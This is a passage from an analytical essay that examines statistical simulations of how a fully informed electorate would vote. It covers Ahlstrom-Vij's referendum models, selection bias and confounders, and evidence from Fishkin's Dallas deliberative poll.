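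Doreen, a hypothetical retired Conservative, voted Leave and wants to bring back hanging. The main model estimates her informed counterpart from the votes of people who share her age, party, region and so on, whatever they think about hanging. In the last model, the counterpart must also share her attitude to punishment. Ahlstrom-Vij prefers the main model's version of Doreen with more facts because of work by Karen Stenner, who holds that a disposition to authoritarianism is probably innate but that a person's environment affects whether it develops. If Doreen had become informed early in life, she might never have come to favour hanging.

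That may be true, but it describes a Doreen who has lived differently since her youth. Telling the present Doreen some facts tomorrow might leave her views on hanging unchanged. Both Doreens could answer all four questions correctly, and we can't tell from the regression which one it is estimating. The argument also counts against his main model, which keeps Doreen a Conservative even though a better-informed young Doreen might have joined a different party. He replies that party identity predicts political attitudes less strongly than authoritarianism does. But how well a trait predicts a vote doesn't show whether better information would have changed the trait.

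Statistical fit cannot settle this either. On a common measure of how well a model accounts for the votes people reported, the three models scored 0.14, 0.20 and 0.24, in the order of the table. The best-fitting model also has the smallest information effect, because adding more of a person's present attitudes to a model makes it better at reproducing their present vote and leaves less for knowledge to explain. An analyst who chose among these models by fit alone would choose the estimate closest to ordinary preference.

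Ahlstrom-Vij averages the results of all the reasonable models, which here gives an effect of a little under five points. All three models show an effect towards Remain, which is some reassurance, although they share the same respondents and the same four questions. But somebody has to decide which models are reasonable. He includes the authoritarianism model despite arguing against it, and without it the average would be 5.7 points. Someone who wanted a particular result could try thousands of specifications and publish the one that produced it. A reader commenting on Cardiff University's *How to vote well* (2019), a blog post in which Ahlstrom-Vij explains the method to voters, called this danger "conceptual gerrymandering". Fixing the list of models before collecting the data would make such selection harder, though people would still have to agree on the list.

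### What the studies found

Most of the early evidence is American. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels tested two reasons for thinking that voters' ignorance might be harmless. Uninformed people might use shortcuts, such as endorsements from groups they trust, to vote as they would have with full information, or their mistakes might cancel out across a large electorate. He fitted a probit model, which is similar to logistic regression, to surveys taken after the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, and used it to estimate how each respondent would have voted if fully informed.

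The results supported neither hypothesis. The estimated probability of an individual's vote differed from the fully informed probability by about ten percentage points on average. Much of this difference cancelled out across voters, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with an informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. In *The Irrational Electorate*, an essay written during the 2008 campaign, Bartels puts the average gap between the real and the simulated popular vote at three points. He adds that voters' actual choices fell about halfway between what they would have chosen if fully informed and what they would have chosen by tossing a coin.

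Three points would be enough to reverse a close election, but Ahlstrom-Vij notes that the simulated winner matched the actual winner in all six elections Bartels studied.

Richard Lau and David Redlawsk studied the same elections but took much more as given: each voter's party loyalty, policy positions and opinion of the candidates' performance. They asked only whether the voter chose the candidate who best matched these attitudes, and about 70 per cent did. Bartels objects that the attitudes may themselves rest on errors. He was answering a different question from theirs, as with the three referendum models, so a voter who dislikes a president because of a false rumour could be voting correctly by their standard and wrongly by his.

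Althaus turned from elections to opinion polls in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998). He compared Americans' answers to policy questions in the 1988 and 1992 National Election Studies with simulated answers from a fully informed public, and concluded that polls often misrepresent the mix of opinion in society because political knowledge is both scarce and unevenly distributed. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (Althaus, 2003) developed this into a challenge to the view that polls give every citizen an equal voice. A random sample may give everyone the same chance of being asked, but because some groups know much less than others, the collective answer can disproportionately reflect the opinions of better-informed groups.

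The book's estimates, as Ahlstrom-Vij reports them, are larger than Bartels's figures for presidential votes. Across all the questions, full information changed an individual's position by 12.8 percentage points on average and the collective result by 6.5. Individual changes averaged 15.7 points on fiscal questions, 14.6 on abortion, 14.1 on welfare and 12.3 on gay rights. The simulated majority or plurality differed from the real one on nearly half the governance questions.

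The gap between 12.8 and 6.5 arises because people move in opposite directions. If everyone moved by exactly 12.8 points on some question, about three quarters of them would have to move one way and a quarter the other way to leave a net change of 6.5. A small collective effect can therefore hide a good deal of individual change. A model with a single value of b doesn't allow people to move in opposite directions, so it may miss much of the effect of information.

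Althaus found that an informed American public would be more dovish but also more interventionist in foreign policy. It would be less conservative on social, environmental and equal-rights questions, and more conservative about morality and about how much government should do. In his Econlib post, Caplan summed up such studies as showing that an informed public would be more socially liberal and more economically conservative, and so more libertarian. That fits some of Althaus's results but not the one on morality. Caplan's own book, *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), also estimates the effects of being informed, and Ahlstrom-Vij describes its effects as comparable but notes that it uses education as the proxy. That is a different kind of evidence, because a degree brings a social circle and a career as well as factual knowledge, while a knowledge test at least measures that knowledge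 directly.

Where voters have more than two parties to choose from, information can change more. Kasper Hansen gives the reason, which is that extra knowledge can push people towards several different parties instead of just one. Ahlstrom-Vij collects four studies of this kind:

- André Blais and colleagues simulated six Canadian elections with three or four parties, and found that one would probably have had a different outcome.
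- Henrik Oscarsson did the same for six Swedish elections with eight main parties, and found two.
- Yosef Bhatti modelled European Parliament elections in Denmark, Finland and Sweden. In several cases a party's simulated support differed from its real support by ten points or more.
- Hansen modelled two Danish elections. The same coalition would have taken office each time, but in one of them, doubling voters' level of information would almost have doubled support for the Conservatives.

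All these simulations hold the parties and their programmes fixed. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that this understates the long-run effect, since parties facing informed voters would have offered different policies at the next election. This is plausible, but including that effect would take the estimate further from what actually happened, since nobody surveyed voters about those hypothetical policies.

A person with a top score may also not be the calm, well-briefed citizen that "fully informed" suggests. The public opinion theorist John Zaller measured political awareness with the same sort of factual test and found that the most aware people are the best at accepting messages that fit their ideology and rejecting the rest. A critic could therefore say that the simulation shows a more partisan public rather than a more informed one. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that following politicians and commentators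 who share your values is a sensible division of labour, and that Zaller denied that elites were leading people to opinions they would abandon if they had the best available information.

The division of labour works only if the specialists pass on accurate facts. Bartels gives reasons to doubt that they do. In 1988, most strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5 per cent to 4.1 per cent. In 1996, most Republicans said that the budget deficit had grown under Bill Clinton, although it had shrunk from 255 billion dollars to 22 billion. He says such mistakes are often most common among people who score well on general political knowledge. So a simulation that raises a Democrat's knowledge score to the maximum might also give her a false belief about inflation. When the parties spread rival versions of the facts, a test of those particular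 facts would be a better basis for the estimate than a general quiz.

### From estimate to voting system

The most modest practical use is to advise individuals. *How to vote well*, a Cardiff University post, links to an online tool that shows British voters how an informed person with their characteristics would probably vote. The post recommends taking the tool's answer into account, because informing oneself takes a long time and may not work.

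Advising one person requires more from the estimate than studying a whole electorate does. As Caplan points out in his Econlib post, a government has to choose one policy for everybody, so it needs to know only how knowledge would change the distribution of opinion. For a single person's choice, the part of behaviour that the regression leaves unexplained also matters. Statisticians call this part the error term, but Caplan suggests that "person-specific preferences" might be a better name. If the tool gives a 55 per cent chance that someone like Doreen would vote Remain when informed, Doreen may well be among the 45 per cent who would not.

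Widespread use of the tool would also distort the vote totals. Suppose 1,000 similar voters each get an estimate of 55 per cent for Remain. The group's enlightened preference is 550 votes to 450, but if everyone follows the tool's recommendation, Remain gets all 1,000 votes. One commenter on the post suggested that voters draw lots according to the estimated probabilities. This would restore the proportions, but most people would find it an odd way to express their preferences.

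Brennan and Ahlstrom-Vij describe a more ambitious use, in which the estimate decides the election. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Brennan briefly discussed what he called government by simulated oracle, and he has since developed it as enlightened preference voting. Every citizen votes, and the electoral authority calculates what a demographically identical public would have chosen if it were fully informed, as measured by a test of basic knowledge.

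Ahlstrom-Vij's modelled democracy works on the same principle, and he has thought more about what voters would experience. Instead of marking a ballot, each person would have a long face-to-face interview about their political preferences and answer the knowledge questions. Small electorates could not use it. The main referendum model estimated 67 quantities, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten observations for each, or 670 in all. He would not attempt a model of that complexity with fewer than 1,000 voters.

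People might not accept the results. Ahlstrom-Vij expects long interviews to make voters feel heard, and he relies on research by Tom Tyler showing that people who feel heard tend to obey the law even when a decision goes against them. The interviews might make voters feel heard, but suppose a protest movement wins a referendum on its demands and the model then finds that an informed majority would reject them. Being overruled by a simulation after winning a vote is different from losing the vote, because the protesters would know that officials had listened to their answers and then substituted others.

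Brennan counts such schemes as epistocracy. Ahlstrom-Vij disagrees, because everyone still votes and because, on his view of real preferences, a government chosen by the model would do what the people want. If someone insists that democracy requires ordinary voting, he replies that the problem lies with their idea of democracy.

He is right that nobody loses the vote, and it is easy to conclude that a citizen's test score therefore makes no difference to their power. The regression works otherwise. Take 100 voters who are alike in every recorded characteristic, with 20 each getting none, one, two, three or four questions right. To keep the sums simple, fit a straight line to their votes rather than a logistic curve, and read off support for Remain at four right answers. In an ordinary count, one person switching from Leave to Remain raises Remain's share by one percentage point. In this simulation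 the effect depends on who switches:

| Questions the switching voter got right | Change in simulated support for Remain |
|---|---|
| Four | +3 points |
| Three | +2 points |
| Two | +1 point |
| One | None |
| None | −1 point |

A Remain vote from someone who got every knowledge question wrong raises the estimate of informed support for Leave. Each vote affects both the average level of support and the estimate of how support changes with knowledge, and an extra Remain vote at the bottom of the knowledge scale makes knowledge look less favourable to Remain. A logistic model would produce different numbers, but the pattern is similar when opinion is fairly evenly divided.

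Ahlstrom-Vij could reply that influence over the estimate is the wrong measure, because each citizen's informed preference has equal weight in the final average. The weights are equal, but this answers the objection only if the estimated preference is really the citizen's own, and the model infers a less-informed citizen's preference largely from how better-informed people voted. Brennan's label therefore seems more accurate, even though the scheme is far gentler than taking away somebody's vote.

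The unequal weights would also affect how people behave. Ahlstrom-Vij responds to the worry that voters would stop informing themselves if a model did it for them by arguing that they would want to know their true preferences. The table suggests a stronger motive, since studying for the test could triple the influence of a vote. It also suggests that a party might advise supporters to report the opposite of what they want if it expects them to fail the test.

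## Whether knowledge causes the estimated change

In the simulation based on the 2017 British survey, when the analyst raises a man's score from one right answer to four, his new vote is estimated by comparing other people who share his recorded characteristics but differ in how much they know. Nobody learned anything between the interview and the simulation, so the analyst treats the difference between those people as the change that learning would make in him. That is right only if knowledge causes the political differences between better-informed and less-informed people with the same recorded characteristics.

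Ingham and Wiens use statins to illustrate what can go wrong. These drugs lower a person's risk of heart disease, but people who take them may have more heart disease than people who don't, because people start taking them when their risk is already high. Someone who compared the two groups might conclude that the pills were dangerous. Similarly, knowledge could improve the judgement of everyone who acquires it, and knowledgeable voters could still choose worse on average than ignorant ones, if whatever led them to learn also affects their votes in some other way. Such a factor is called a confounder, and the error it produces is selection bias.

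Ingham and Wiens direct this argument at the claim that competent voters are more likely to vote correctly. It applies equally to enlightened preferences. Estimating these requires no standard of correct voting, but a confounder would still distort the estimated information effect.

### A nine-point effect from nothing

Suppose a survey records 1,000 people as identical in age, income, education, party and so on. Half of them are politically driven, meaning that they love arguing and follow the news to win arguments, but the survey does not ask about this. Eighty per cent of the driven people pass the knowledge test, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Seventy per cent of the driven people support Policy A, compared with 40 per cent of the rest, and learning more does not change anybody's mind about it.

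| | Driven | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Number who pass the test | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Support for A among those who pass | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| Support for A among those who fail | 70% | 40% | 46% |
| Support for A in total | 70% | 40% | 55% |

The 500 people who pass include 280 driven supporters of A and 40 other supporters, so 64 per cent of those who pass support A. The analyst sees only the right-hand column. He gives everyone the score of those who passed and reports that 64 per cent of an informed public would support A, rather than 55, an information effect of nine points when the true effect is zero.

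The error equals the gap in support between the driven and the rest, multiplied by the amount by which the driven are over-represented among those who pass. The gap is 30 points, and the driven make up 80 per cent of those who pass but 50 per cent of the whole group, so the error is 30 × 0.3 = 9 points.

Selection can also reverse the apparent direction of a real effect. Suppose that 40 per cent of the driven and 70 per cent of the rest would support A if they failed the test, and that the knowledge needed to pass adds nine points to anyone's support. Total support is then 59.5 per cent and would rise to 64 per cent if everyone learned it. But support among those who pass is only 55 per cent, so the analyst reports that support would fall by 4.5 points when it would actually rise by 4.5.

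Asking people about their political drive removes only part of the false effect. If a survey question added to the original example classifies people correctly as driven or not 80 per cent of the time, holding the answer constant shrinks the false effect from 9 points to about 6.6. This is because the group classified as undriven still includes many driven people, who are the most likely to pass.

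### Who becomes informed

The best-known argument of this kind is Estlund's demographic objection that educated voters may share the prejudices of the rich and white. A designer could adjust the votes so that educated voters matched the whole population in race and class, but Estlund thinks it reasonable to worry that they would still differ in ways nobody had identified. Brennan replies that the most likely source of trouble is selfish voting, and that people do not, on average, vote selfishly.

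Ingham and Wiens reply that the objection doesn't depend on voters being selfish or prejudiced. In one of their examples, Party A is the better choice at an election and Party B has a history of tolerating racial division. Members of the racial majority are more likely to have gone to university, and so more likely to pass a competence exam. Members of the minority distrust B, or they work in unionised jobs and have come to like A because of its ties to the unions. Those who pass the exam are then less likely to choose A than those who fail, though none of them need be selfish or prejudiced.

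Expertise does not always raise this problem. Engineers differ from the public in gender and class, but Ingham and Wiens see no reason why those differences should affect which of two bridge designs an engineer prefers. Such differences have far more effect on how people vote.

Brennan proposed the simulated oracle partly to get around the demographic objection, since it holds demographic characteristics constant. The method works only if the survey has recorded every confounder. Ingham and Wiens propose a good test of this, which is to ask why some people get full marks and others don't when they are alike in everything the model controls for. Those who get full marks may be more ambitious or more intelligent, which also affects their careers and incomes. They may be more conscientious, which is associated with success at school and, in some political settings, with conservatism. Or they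 may enjoy collecting facts that confirm what they already believe.

This last possibility deserves particular attention in the case of political knowledge. One vote almost never decides an election, so a citizen gains little by studying for it. People who study anyway often have another motive, such as loyalty to a side or a wish to impress their friends, and such motives are likely to affect their votes too.

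Robison examined panel data, which follow the same people over time, and found little sign that people who care more about an issue know more, or go on to learn more, about where candidates stand. This counts against one simple version of the argument about motives. But Robison also concludes that researchers need better measures of how much people care, and loyalty to a party is a different motive from concern about an issue.

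Althaus's estimates survive a long list of controls, as Caplan emphasises in Econlib's *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*. Caplan quotes a sceptical review by the political scientist Robert Erikson, who remarks that full information would move economic preferences to the right, most of all among the poor, and so narrow class divisions. Caplan suspects that political scientists distrust this finding because they dislike it. That would be a bad reason. A better one is that poor people who do well in a political quiz are unusual among the poor, and may expect to be richer in ten years or have mostly richer friends. The simulation extends their views to everybody on the same income, and controlling for present income does not control for the income people expect.

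### Partisans at the top of the scale

If Zaller's theory is right and well-informed people are best at rejecting the other side's messages, a more informed public would be more polarised. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts this and does not want his model to remove the polarisation. He argues that politics is largely about who deserves what, and that a simulation that deleted people's convictions on that question would no longer represent those people. He also argues that informed people do not merely repeat what politicians tell them, citing Adam Berinsky's finding that people form opinions even when politicians send no clear message, and resist messages that conflict with their ethnic attachments.

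This is a reasonable defence of the informed partisan, but it does little for someone with no side. Colin, a hypothetical respondent, has no party or strong opinions and gets one question right out of four. It helps that the model compares him with other people who name no party, but those who got full marks probably include many who dislike every party and have fierce views about Europe. If Colin read a newspaper every day for a year, he might know as much as they do and still not share their feelings.

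Some critics of epistocracy argue that informed voters reason worse than ignorant ones. Their main evidence comes from experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who gave participants a 17-question test of political knowledge and divided them at the median score. The more knowledgeable half were more likely to seek out arguments they already agreed with and put more effort into attacking arguments they disagreed with, and their beliefs moved further apart.

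In *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, Adam Gibbons defends epistocracy against this charge. He notes that a median split on questions such as what majority Congress needs to override a veto does not identify experts. Some epistocratic schemes would give power only to people with deep knowledge of economics or political science, and the experiments don't show how such people reason. He concedes there is little evidence that they reason better.

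The less knowledgeable participants were not especially fair-minded either. Taber and Lodge thought that they lacked the motivation and ability to defend their attitudes, and found their views just as extreme as those of the more knowledgeable participants. Gibbons adds that being ready to change one's mind is not always good. For instance, less informed voters respond more to the state of the economy, but they may reward a president for a good spell before the election and forget the earlier years.

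Gibbons's most interesting reply is that biased reasoning seems to come from motivation rather than from knowing facts. An epistocracy could therefore test for fair-mindedness as well as knowledge and give extra votes to people who have both. He admits this would be hard. Cheap tests of general rationality might select the wrong people, and direct tests of how someone handles political evidence would probably cost too much to give to millions of voters.

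This is reasonable advice on choosing voters, but accepting it comes close to conceding the objection to simulating an informed public, because a motive that produces both knowledge and slanted reasoning is what Ingham and Wiens mean by a confounder. The point about experts doesn't answer the objection either. The simulation relies on short quizzes much like those in the experiments, and a harder test would leave very few top scorers from whom to estimate everybody else's views. An analyst could also measure fair-mindedness and raise that score, but the result would no longer be an informed preference, because it would correct people's reasoning as well as their facts.

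### What the quiz stands for

A different complaint is that the test leaves out what voters most need to know. Some researchers, including Bartels, measure political knowledge by the interviewer's impression of how informed a person seems. Others ask general factual questions, or questions about the current campaign, such as which candidate used which slogan. Sekhon, in *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, reports Zaller's estimates of the reliability of these measures, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that isn't noise. The estimates are 0.78 for the interviewers' ratings and 0.89 for a battery of 27 questions, compared with only 0.4 to 0.6 for ordinary survey questions about policy.

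The tests measure something fairly consistently, but it is less clear whether they measure the right thing. Some studies find that knowledge of a particular subject matters separately from general political knowledge, but Zaller found that general measures did almost as well as specialised ones. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks the exact mix of questions matters little, and adds that election survey designers have decades of experience in choosing them. But tests with different questions can give similar results and all miss the same relevant knowledge. A voter might be able to name every party leader but not know what a customs union is, and the second matters more in a referendum on Europe.

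Short quizzes can be defended on the ground that people who can answer them know a great deal else, but the better a question indicates wide knowledge, the less we can interpret the estimated effect as the effect of learning the answer. A woman can name the Speaker of the House because she has followed politics for twenty years. If someone tells her neighbour the Speaker's name, he has learned one name. To become as knowledgeable as she is, he would have to live somewhat as she has, and two decades of political reading might well bring him new friends, a new party and new ambitions.

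### When knowledge pushes people apart

In 2001, George W. Bush signed a large tax cut that benefited the rich most. Bartels found that better-informed Americans were more likely to oppose it and attributed much of its public support to ignorance. Arthur Lupia and three colleagues reanalysed the same survey in 2007 and found that, among conservatives and Republicans, support for the tax cut rose with information. Bartels's model had assumed that information moved everyone's opinion in the same direction.

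An invented example shows how much this assumption can matter. A sample contains 600 liberals and 400 conservatives. Among people who know nothing about the tax cut, half of each group supports it. Among people who know a lot about it, 20 per cent of liberals and 80 per cent of conservatives support it. If the analyst assumes that knowledge affects both groups equally, the estimated effect is a fall of six percentage points, so the fully informed estimate for a conservative is 44 per cent when it should be 80. The estimate for the whole public, also 44 per cent, is correct. Someone who wants only the total may never notice the mistake, but a tool that advises individual voters would advise conservatives against a tax cut that most of them would support if fully informed.

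Lupia and his colleagues were right about the model's fault, and allowing separate effects for different groups fixes it. But this fix does not show that information caused the estimated change in either group. Conservatives who know a lot about politics may be more committed conservatives, who would have backed a Republican president's tax cut whether or not they knew the details. The analysis still compares different people, and Zaller's theory would predict the same pattern.

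### Is a possible bias enough?

Ahlstrom-Vij considers Estlund's version of the worry about unidentified confounders, which uses education as the proxy for being informed. He thinks knowledge tests avoid the specific problem with education but agrees that any proxy could carry some hidden bias. He replies that if critics can name the missing variable, the analyst should add it and build a better model. Otherwise, they are objecting only that some bias might exist, and insisting on ruling that out demands certainty. No electoral system could meet that demand, since low turnout, redrawn districts and voter suppression can all make a result differ from what the public wants.

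The reply "build a better model" works against a critic who has no specific variables in mind. But Ingham and Wiens name variables, such as ambition, conscientiousness and ideological motivation, that election surveys measure badly or not at all. The reply is a weak answer when the data do not exist, and the example above shows how little a rough measure may achieve. Ingham and Wiens ask for a reason to think that the people who learn about politics are otherwise like the people who don't, but they don't demand certainty.

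They overstate their case, though, when they say that we have no reason at all to expect better decisions from more competent voters. A difference that persists after an analyst controls for a dozen characteristics is some evidence that knowledge matters. It is more useful to ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the difference.

The rule from the worked example gives a rough answer for the referendum. Suppose that people with some unrecorded trait were 30 percentage points more likely to vote Remain than otherwise similar people without it. To produce the main model's 5.1-point effect by itself, the trait would have to be 17 percentage points more common among top scorers than in the whole sample (30 × 0.17 = 5.1). Such a trait would be strong but not implausible. To account for the 2.5 points that remained once the model included authoritarianism, a difference of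 about eight percentage points would be enough.

Controlling for authoritarianism halved the estimated effect, but the smaller estimate is not necessarily more accurate. A disposition that people had from childhood may have both put them off learning about politics and led them to vote Leave, in which case the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. But if learning about politics makes people less authoritarian, the control removes part of the effect it was meant to isolate. A single survey cannot distinguish these explanations because it does not record whether people's authoritarianism or their political knowledge came first.

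### Following the same people

Sekhon used surveys that interviewed the same people more than once. He matched each voter who became better informed during a campaign with one who had given similar answers in the first interview but whose level of information stayed the same, then compared how much each had changed by the end. The two had to match exactly on party and previous vote, and statistically on everything else in the first interview, which in most of the surveys meant several hundred variables. He settled the matching before looking at any results, so he could not choose the version that gave the answer he wanted.

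In September, voters in the United States whose information had changed differed from their matches, but by election day the difference was no longer statistically significant. In Mexico's 2000 election, the difference lasted until the vote. His explanation is that in an established democracy the parties, polls and campaign give inattentive people enough cues to vote as attentive people do, while newer democracies lack these aids.

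Sekhon also reanalysed the presidential elections that Bartels had studied. Bartels had left party loyalty and ideology out of his model because they might themselves result from information. When Sekhon added them, along with interactions between variables, the information effects disappeared. This result has the same ambiguity as the one involving the authoritarianism score. The effects also disappeared when he kept Bartels's variables but used a method that gives less weight to voters whom the model predicts very badly. This second result is more worrying for Bartels. Sekhon found many such voters and concluded that the model described much of the data poorly.

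The panel finding also has weaknesses. Measured changes in knowledge are noisy. If a rating has a reliability of 0.78, and people's true levels of knowledge at two interviews correlate at 0.9 (an assumed figure), about three quarters of the variation in measured change is error. This noise pulls the estimate of any real effect towards zero. It can hardly be the whole explanation, since the same design detected differences in Mexico and in September. The knowledge people gain during a few months of campaigning is also small compared with the difference between the bottom and the top of a knowledge scale.

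Matching on the first interview controls for differences between people at the start of the campaign, if the survey recorded them, but not for what happened to people afterwards. If Jane started dating a party activist in August, she may have learned more about politics but changed her vote for reasons that had little to do with what she learned.

Sekhon does not claim that American voters choose as they would with perfect information, because informed and uninformed people can make the same mistakes, which a comparison between them will not reveal. He also does not try to estimate what would happen if everyone became informed, because candidates, parties and newspapers would all behave differently. If he is right about the United States, a correct simulation based on the usual measures of knowledge would give a result close to the actual vote. Much of the gap that Bartels reported would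 then be a difference between two kinds of voter. Bartels's estimate would differ from ordinary preference, but it would not show what anybody would think if informed.

Separating cause from selection requires that something other than people's own interests determine who learns. A proposal by the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra happens to meet this requirement. Before each election, officials would invite randomly chosen citizens to a course on the choices before them, and those who took part would get the vote. Ingham and Wiens point out that if everyone invited attends, these voters differ from the rest of the public only in how the course has affected them. Brennan's version adds a final exam and takes the vote away from those who fail. This brings back selection bias, because partisans may work harder to pass and the organisers' opinions may influence the questions.

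A researcher who gives information to people chosen at random has to keep the participants who did not take anything in. These participants are not a random part of the group, so dropping them because they never became informed would mean once again comparing people who learn with people who don't.

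## Checking the estimate against people who are informed

Researchers can check a simulation of informed opinion by informing a sample of people and seeing what they then want. They can also find people who already know a subject well and observe what they choose. Both methods replace a model's prediction with real choices, but researchers still have to show that these people represent everyone else.

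### A weekend in Dallas

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and means to consider it properly. Organisers survey a random sample before giving it any information. They then bring the sample together, usually for a long weekend, and hand out briefing materials checked by experts with opposing views. Participants meet in small moderated groups to discuss the arguments for and against each proposal and agree on questions for panels of competing experts. At the end they answer the original questionnaire again in private. They are not asked to reach a consensus or vote publicly, which reduces the pressure to follow the majority.

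One such event, America in One Room, took place at a Dallas hotel in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that 526 registered voters took part and all but three stayed to the end. A control group of 844 answered almost the same questions over the same period, without the briefing or the discussions. Everyone rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The analysis focuses on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply, and some of the changes were very large.

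| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | Republicans | 69% | 48% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
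| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Enrol everyone in a more generous Medicare | Democrats | 70% | 56% |

The control group hardly changed. The two parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. People who began at the extremes also moved. For example, Republicans who had rated repeal of the Affordable Care Act at 10 rated it 7.35 on average afterwards. Someone at 10 can only move down, so a repeated survey would show some of this change by chance. But on all 26 proposals, the most extreme participants converged significantly more than their counterparts in the control group, so chance doesn't fully explain the change.

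The results broadly agree with the simulations. As Althaus's estimates would suggest, the average participant moved left on immigration and right on the economy, and supporters of both parties became more favourable to the trade pact. The agreement is encouraging because the methods are so different, although Althaus's surveys were conducted about three decades earlier and asked different questions.

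A more direct test would simulate each Dallas participant's informed answers and compare them with the answers people gave on the Sunday. This is possible because the first questionnaire included seven questions on general political knowledge. Among Republican participants, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 per cent to 34. If the simulation reduced it only to 60, then either the regression misses most of the effect of information, or the weekend did much more than inform people.

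### What changed their minds?

Besides receiving facts, participants in the weekend heard arguments and spent three days with their political opponents. Their final answers are closer to reflective preferences than a simulated answer is, because they had considered reasons on both sides. But since everyone received the facts, heard the arguments and met their opponents, the before-and-after comparison does not show which of these mattered.

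Fishkin and colleagues doubt that the facts alone changed participants' opinions. They cite earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts of the process separately and found little or no change of opinion among people who only received information. Friendliness may also have mattered. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' feelings towards Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' feelings towards Democrats from 20 to 35. This complicates the estimate. Many participants had relatives or acquaintances who were undocumented, and talked about them. Those who listened learned something that a political quiz would not measure. They may also have begun to care about people they did not care about before, in which case their aims changed along with their beliefs.

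Researchers can study this because the organisers assigned people at random to roughly 40 groups of about 13. If people who started with the same opinions ended with different ones depending on their group, the public's considered opinion would depend partly on how people were grouped. This would be a real case of the problem Nadia faced with her cabin and her crowded house.

Other researchers have given people facts without the discussion. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) used ordinary surveys and experiments that randomly chose who received a particular fact about policy, such as whether the crime rate was rising or falling, or how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. These facts significantly influenced people's political judgements, and Gilens concluded that ignorance of such facts leads many Americans to hold opinions they would not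 otherwise hold. Selection bias cannot easily explain the experimental differences, because participants did not choose whether to learn the fact.

Gilens also found that tests of general political knowledge do not adequately capture the effect of specific facts, which was largest for people with the most general knowledge. These findings, like the partisan mistakes about inflation and the deficit that Bartels described, are a problem for simulations based on a general quiz.

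Single facts moved opinion, but briefing materials in some deliberative polls did not. One likely reason is that balanced materials push people in both directions, whereas a surprising fact about foreign aid pushes most of them the same way. Fishkin and colleagues' warning that unwelcome information can backfire and entrench people's views now looks exaggerated. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for backfiring on 52 issues and found almost no sign of it.

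An experiment that gives people a single fact tests the first operation of idealisation, adding information, more cleanly than a weekend of discussion can. It does not test whether people reason well about the fact, or whether another fact would change their opinion again. People who learn how small the foreign aid budget is may no longer want to cut it. If the researcher had instead told them, also truthfully, about an aid project whose money disappeared, they might have wanted a larger cut than before. Either answer would be better informed than the original, but neither would come from someone who knew both facts.

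### Ten months later

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed the Dallas participants again in July 2020. They converted each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before the weekend | Just after it | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
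| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

On immigration, where opinion had moved most, less than a third of the change remained. On the economy, about an eighth remained. On health care, nearly all of the change remained, but it had been small. These figures probably overstate the lasting effect on policy views, which seemed to disappear when Fishkin and colleagues compared the participants with the control group over the same ten months.

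They don't think this undermines deliberative polling as a form of consultation, because they see its purpose as learning what the public thinks when the issues are fresh and people have really engaged with the arguments. Afterwards memories fade, and people return to their usual friends and news sources, in this case during a bitter election campaign.

That is a good defence if the participants forgot what had persuaded them. But the mood of the group may have swayed them, and they may have returned to their own opinions once they got home. The scores in the table are consistent with both explanations. Researchers could test them by reminding a random half of the participants of the facts and arguments before the later survey. If those people went back to their Sunday answers, forgetting would be the better explanation. If they remembered the arguments well and still rejected their Sunday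 answers, then those answers had not become stable reflective preferences.

The participants' voting intentions are harder to explain. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points in the control group and by 28.2 points among those who had been to Dallas. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". After the weekend, participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think that their political opinions were worth hearing.

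However, the two groups differed from the start. The participants included fewer people with no education beyond high school (by 11 percentage points), fewer white people (8 points) and fewer homeowners (9 points), and their policy scores were about a third of a point more liberal. Fishkin and colleagues show that these differences stayed much the same as people dropped out of the study. This rules out dropout as the cause of the gap, but the initial differences could still have produced some of it.

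Their stronger evidence comes from a statistical model that they fitted to the control group's voting intentions, using what people had said in 2019, including their opinions of Biden and Trump. They then used the model to predict the participants' intentions. It predicted most of them well but underestimated support for Biden among people with middling policy scores, especially those between 4 and 5. So the initial differences they measured do not seem to fully explain why the two groups' voting intentions differed.

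The awakening doesn't explain much of people's choice of candidate either. Paying attention to the campaign, feeling that their views were worth hearing and knowing more about politics helped to explain whether people intended to vote, but hardly affected whom they intended to vote for. The changes in participants' policy opinions over the weekend raised the estimated probability of voting for Biden by about two percentage points overall, and by about five among people in the middle of the scale. Most of the gap remains unexplained. It would be a mistake to treat the participants' votes as the informed preference of the American electorate, especially since their policy opinions had largely reverted.

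### Is a weekend long enough?

Althaus doubts that a weekend can make anyone informed, partly because, as Ahlstrom-Vij explains, the background knowledge people build up over years affects how they interpret anything new.

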